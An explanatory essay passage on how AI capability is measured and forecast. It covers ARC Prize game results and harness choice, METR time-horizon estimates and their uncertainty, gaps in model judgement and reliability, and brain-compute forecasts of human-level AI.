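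Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it is fairer to compare it with the 62.7% Astra scored with the same harness. It is less clear which harness is fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human players could remember what they had been thinking, which is closer to the Provider Adapter, but they had no scratch pad. ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

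ARC Prize also compared how much experience Astra and people needed, measured in actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

Training Astra took a great deal of data, but afterwards it could learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical successful player. This weakens the claim that AI systems can learn only from enormous amounts of data. Astra learned this efficiently partly by inventing a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game. However, the Standard harness run cost $26,098, enough to pay people for about 2,000 attempts at a game at ARC Prize's rate of $12.78 per attempt, before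 bonuses.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra has it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. None of this is true of learning to cook in someone else's kitchen or to calm an angry customer.

### Tasks that take people hours or days

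METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long skilled people took to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

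The last figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and too few were harder to show where it would fail. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its collection in January for *Time Horizon 1.1*, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

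On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

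Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

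A long time horizon also doesn't mean that a model is reliable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard and that METR's earlier graph covered only software. He gives the example that a model with a sixteen-hour horizon for programming may not be able to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

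Time horizons are shorter in records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026, November update) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

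In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used such data to estimate the length of tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

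Some of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times came from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A task that counts as five hours in METR's collection might therefore count as half an hour inside a company. Naam's figures are still a good reason not to assume that a system with a one-week horizon could replace an employee for a week. They don't show that progress has stopped, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

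OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback has been negative. His article is a collection of impressions, but it fits METR's results on judgement.

Training is a plausible reason for this pattern. Reinforcement learning works better for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answer, than for choosing a research topic, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. If this explanation is correct, giving a model as many connections as a brain might not alone improve its judgement. But nobody has trained a model with 10^15 parameters, so more connections might still help.

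All of these tests take place on a computer. They don't measure whether current systems can fold laundry, repair a tap or learn to ride a bicycle, so they can't show that any system has the full range of abilities a brain supports.

### Forecasts based on the brain

Forecasters have long used the brain to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. In 1988 Moravec combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the historical growth of computer hardware and predicted human-level machines around 2028. He was right that hardware would catch up, since by 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer was hundreds of times faster than the highest estimate his method gives for the brain. But his method couldn't show how long it would take to find the right program, and it is too early to tell whether his date was right.

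A different kind of forecast, from 2022, compared training instead of speed. It multiplied the number of operations a system performs per second by the length of time it spends learning:

$$P = C \times T.$$

Here *C* is the speed, *T* is the learning time and *P* is the total computation. The forecast assumed that, with good enough designs and learning methods, *P* largely determines how capable a system is. It gave these estimates:

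| System | Total learning computation |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a network that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| The language areas of a human brain | 10^24 |
| A whole human brain | 10^25 |

The forecast, based on the expected growth in training, put human-level AI between 2026 and 2032, with a probability of about 75% by 2032. As predicted, training soon exceeded the human total, and systems became more general as it grew. The approach also explains why language models became fluent before any machine could do everything people do, since the brain's language areas need only a tenth of the computation in the table.

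But such different systems are hard to rank by intelligence. AlphaGo's total is 50 times the lizard's, yet AlphaGo can only play Go, while a lizard can find food, avoid predators and regulate its temperature. VPT learned from roughly eight years' worth of human play and can make diamond tools in Minecraft. A raven presumably couldn't learn to do that without a lot of help, but that doesn't make VPT better than a raven at surviving in a forest.

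The forecast is also difficult to refute. The training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP was already 50 times the forecast's figure for a human brain, yet models still have trouble with judgement and reliability. This doesn't contradict the forecast, which treated computation as a limit on ability and allowed for the possibility that new algorithms might be necessary. Those assumptions are reasonable, but with them one can blame the algorithm whenever a large enough system falls short.

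Forecasts of this kind also depend on the assumption that brains and machines achieve about as much with each operation. This may be wrong, because evolution favoured brains that used little energy and could grow from a single cell, while engineers can buy more electricity and copy trained weights. A machine might therefore need many times more or many times fewer operations than a brain to learn the same thing.

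Exponential growth limits how far such errors shift a forecast. Underestimating the requirement by a factor of 100 would make the forecast about three years too early if the computation available for training doubles every six months, and about 13 years too early if it doubles every two years.
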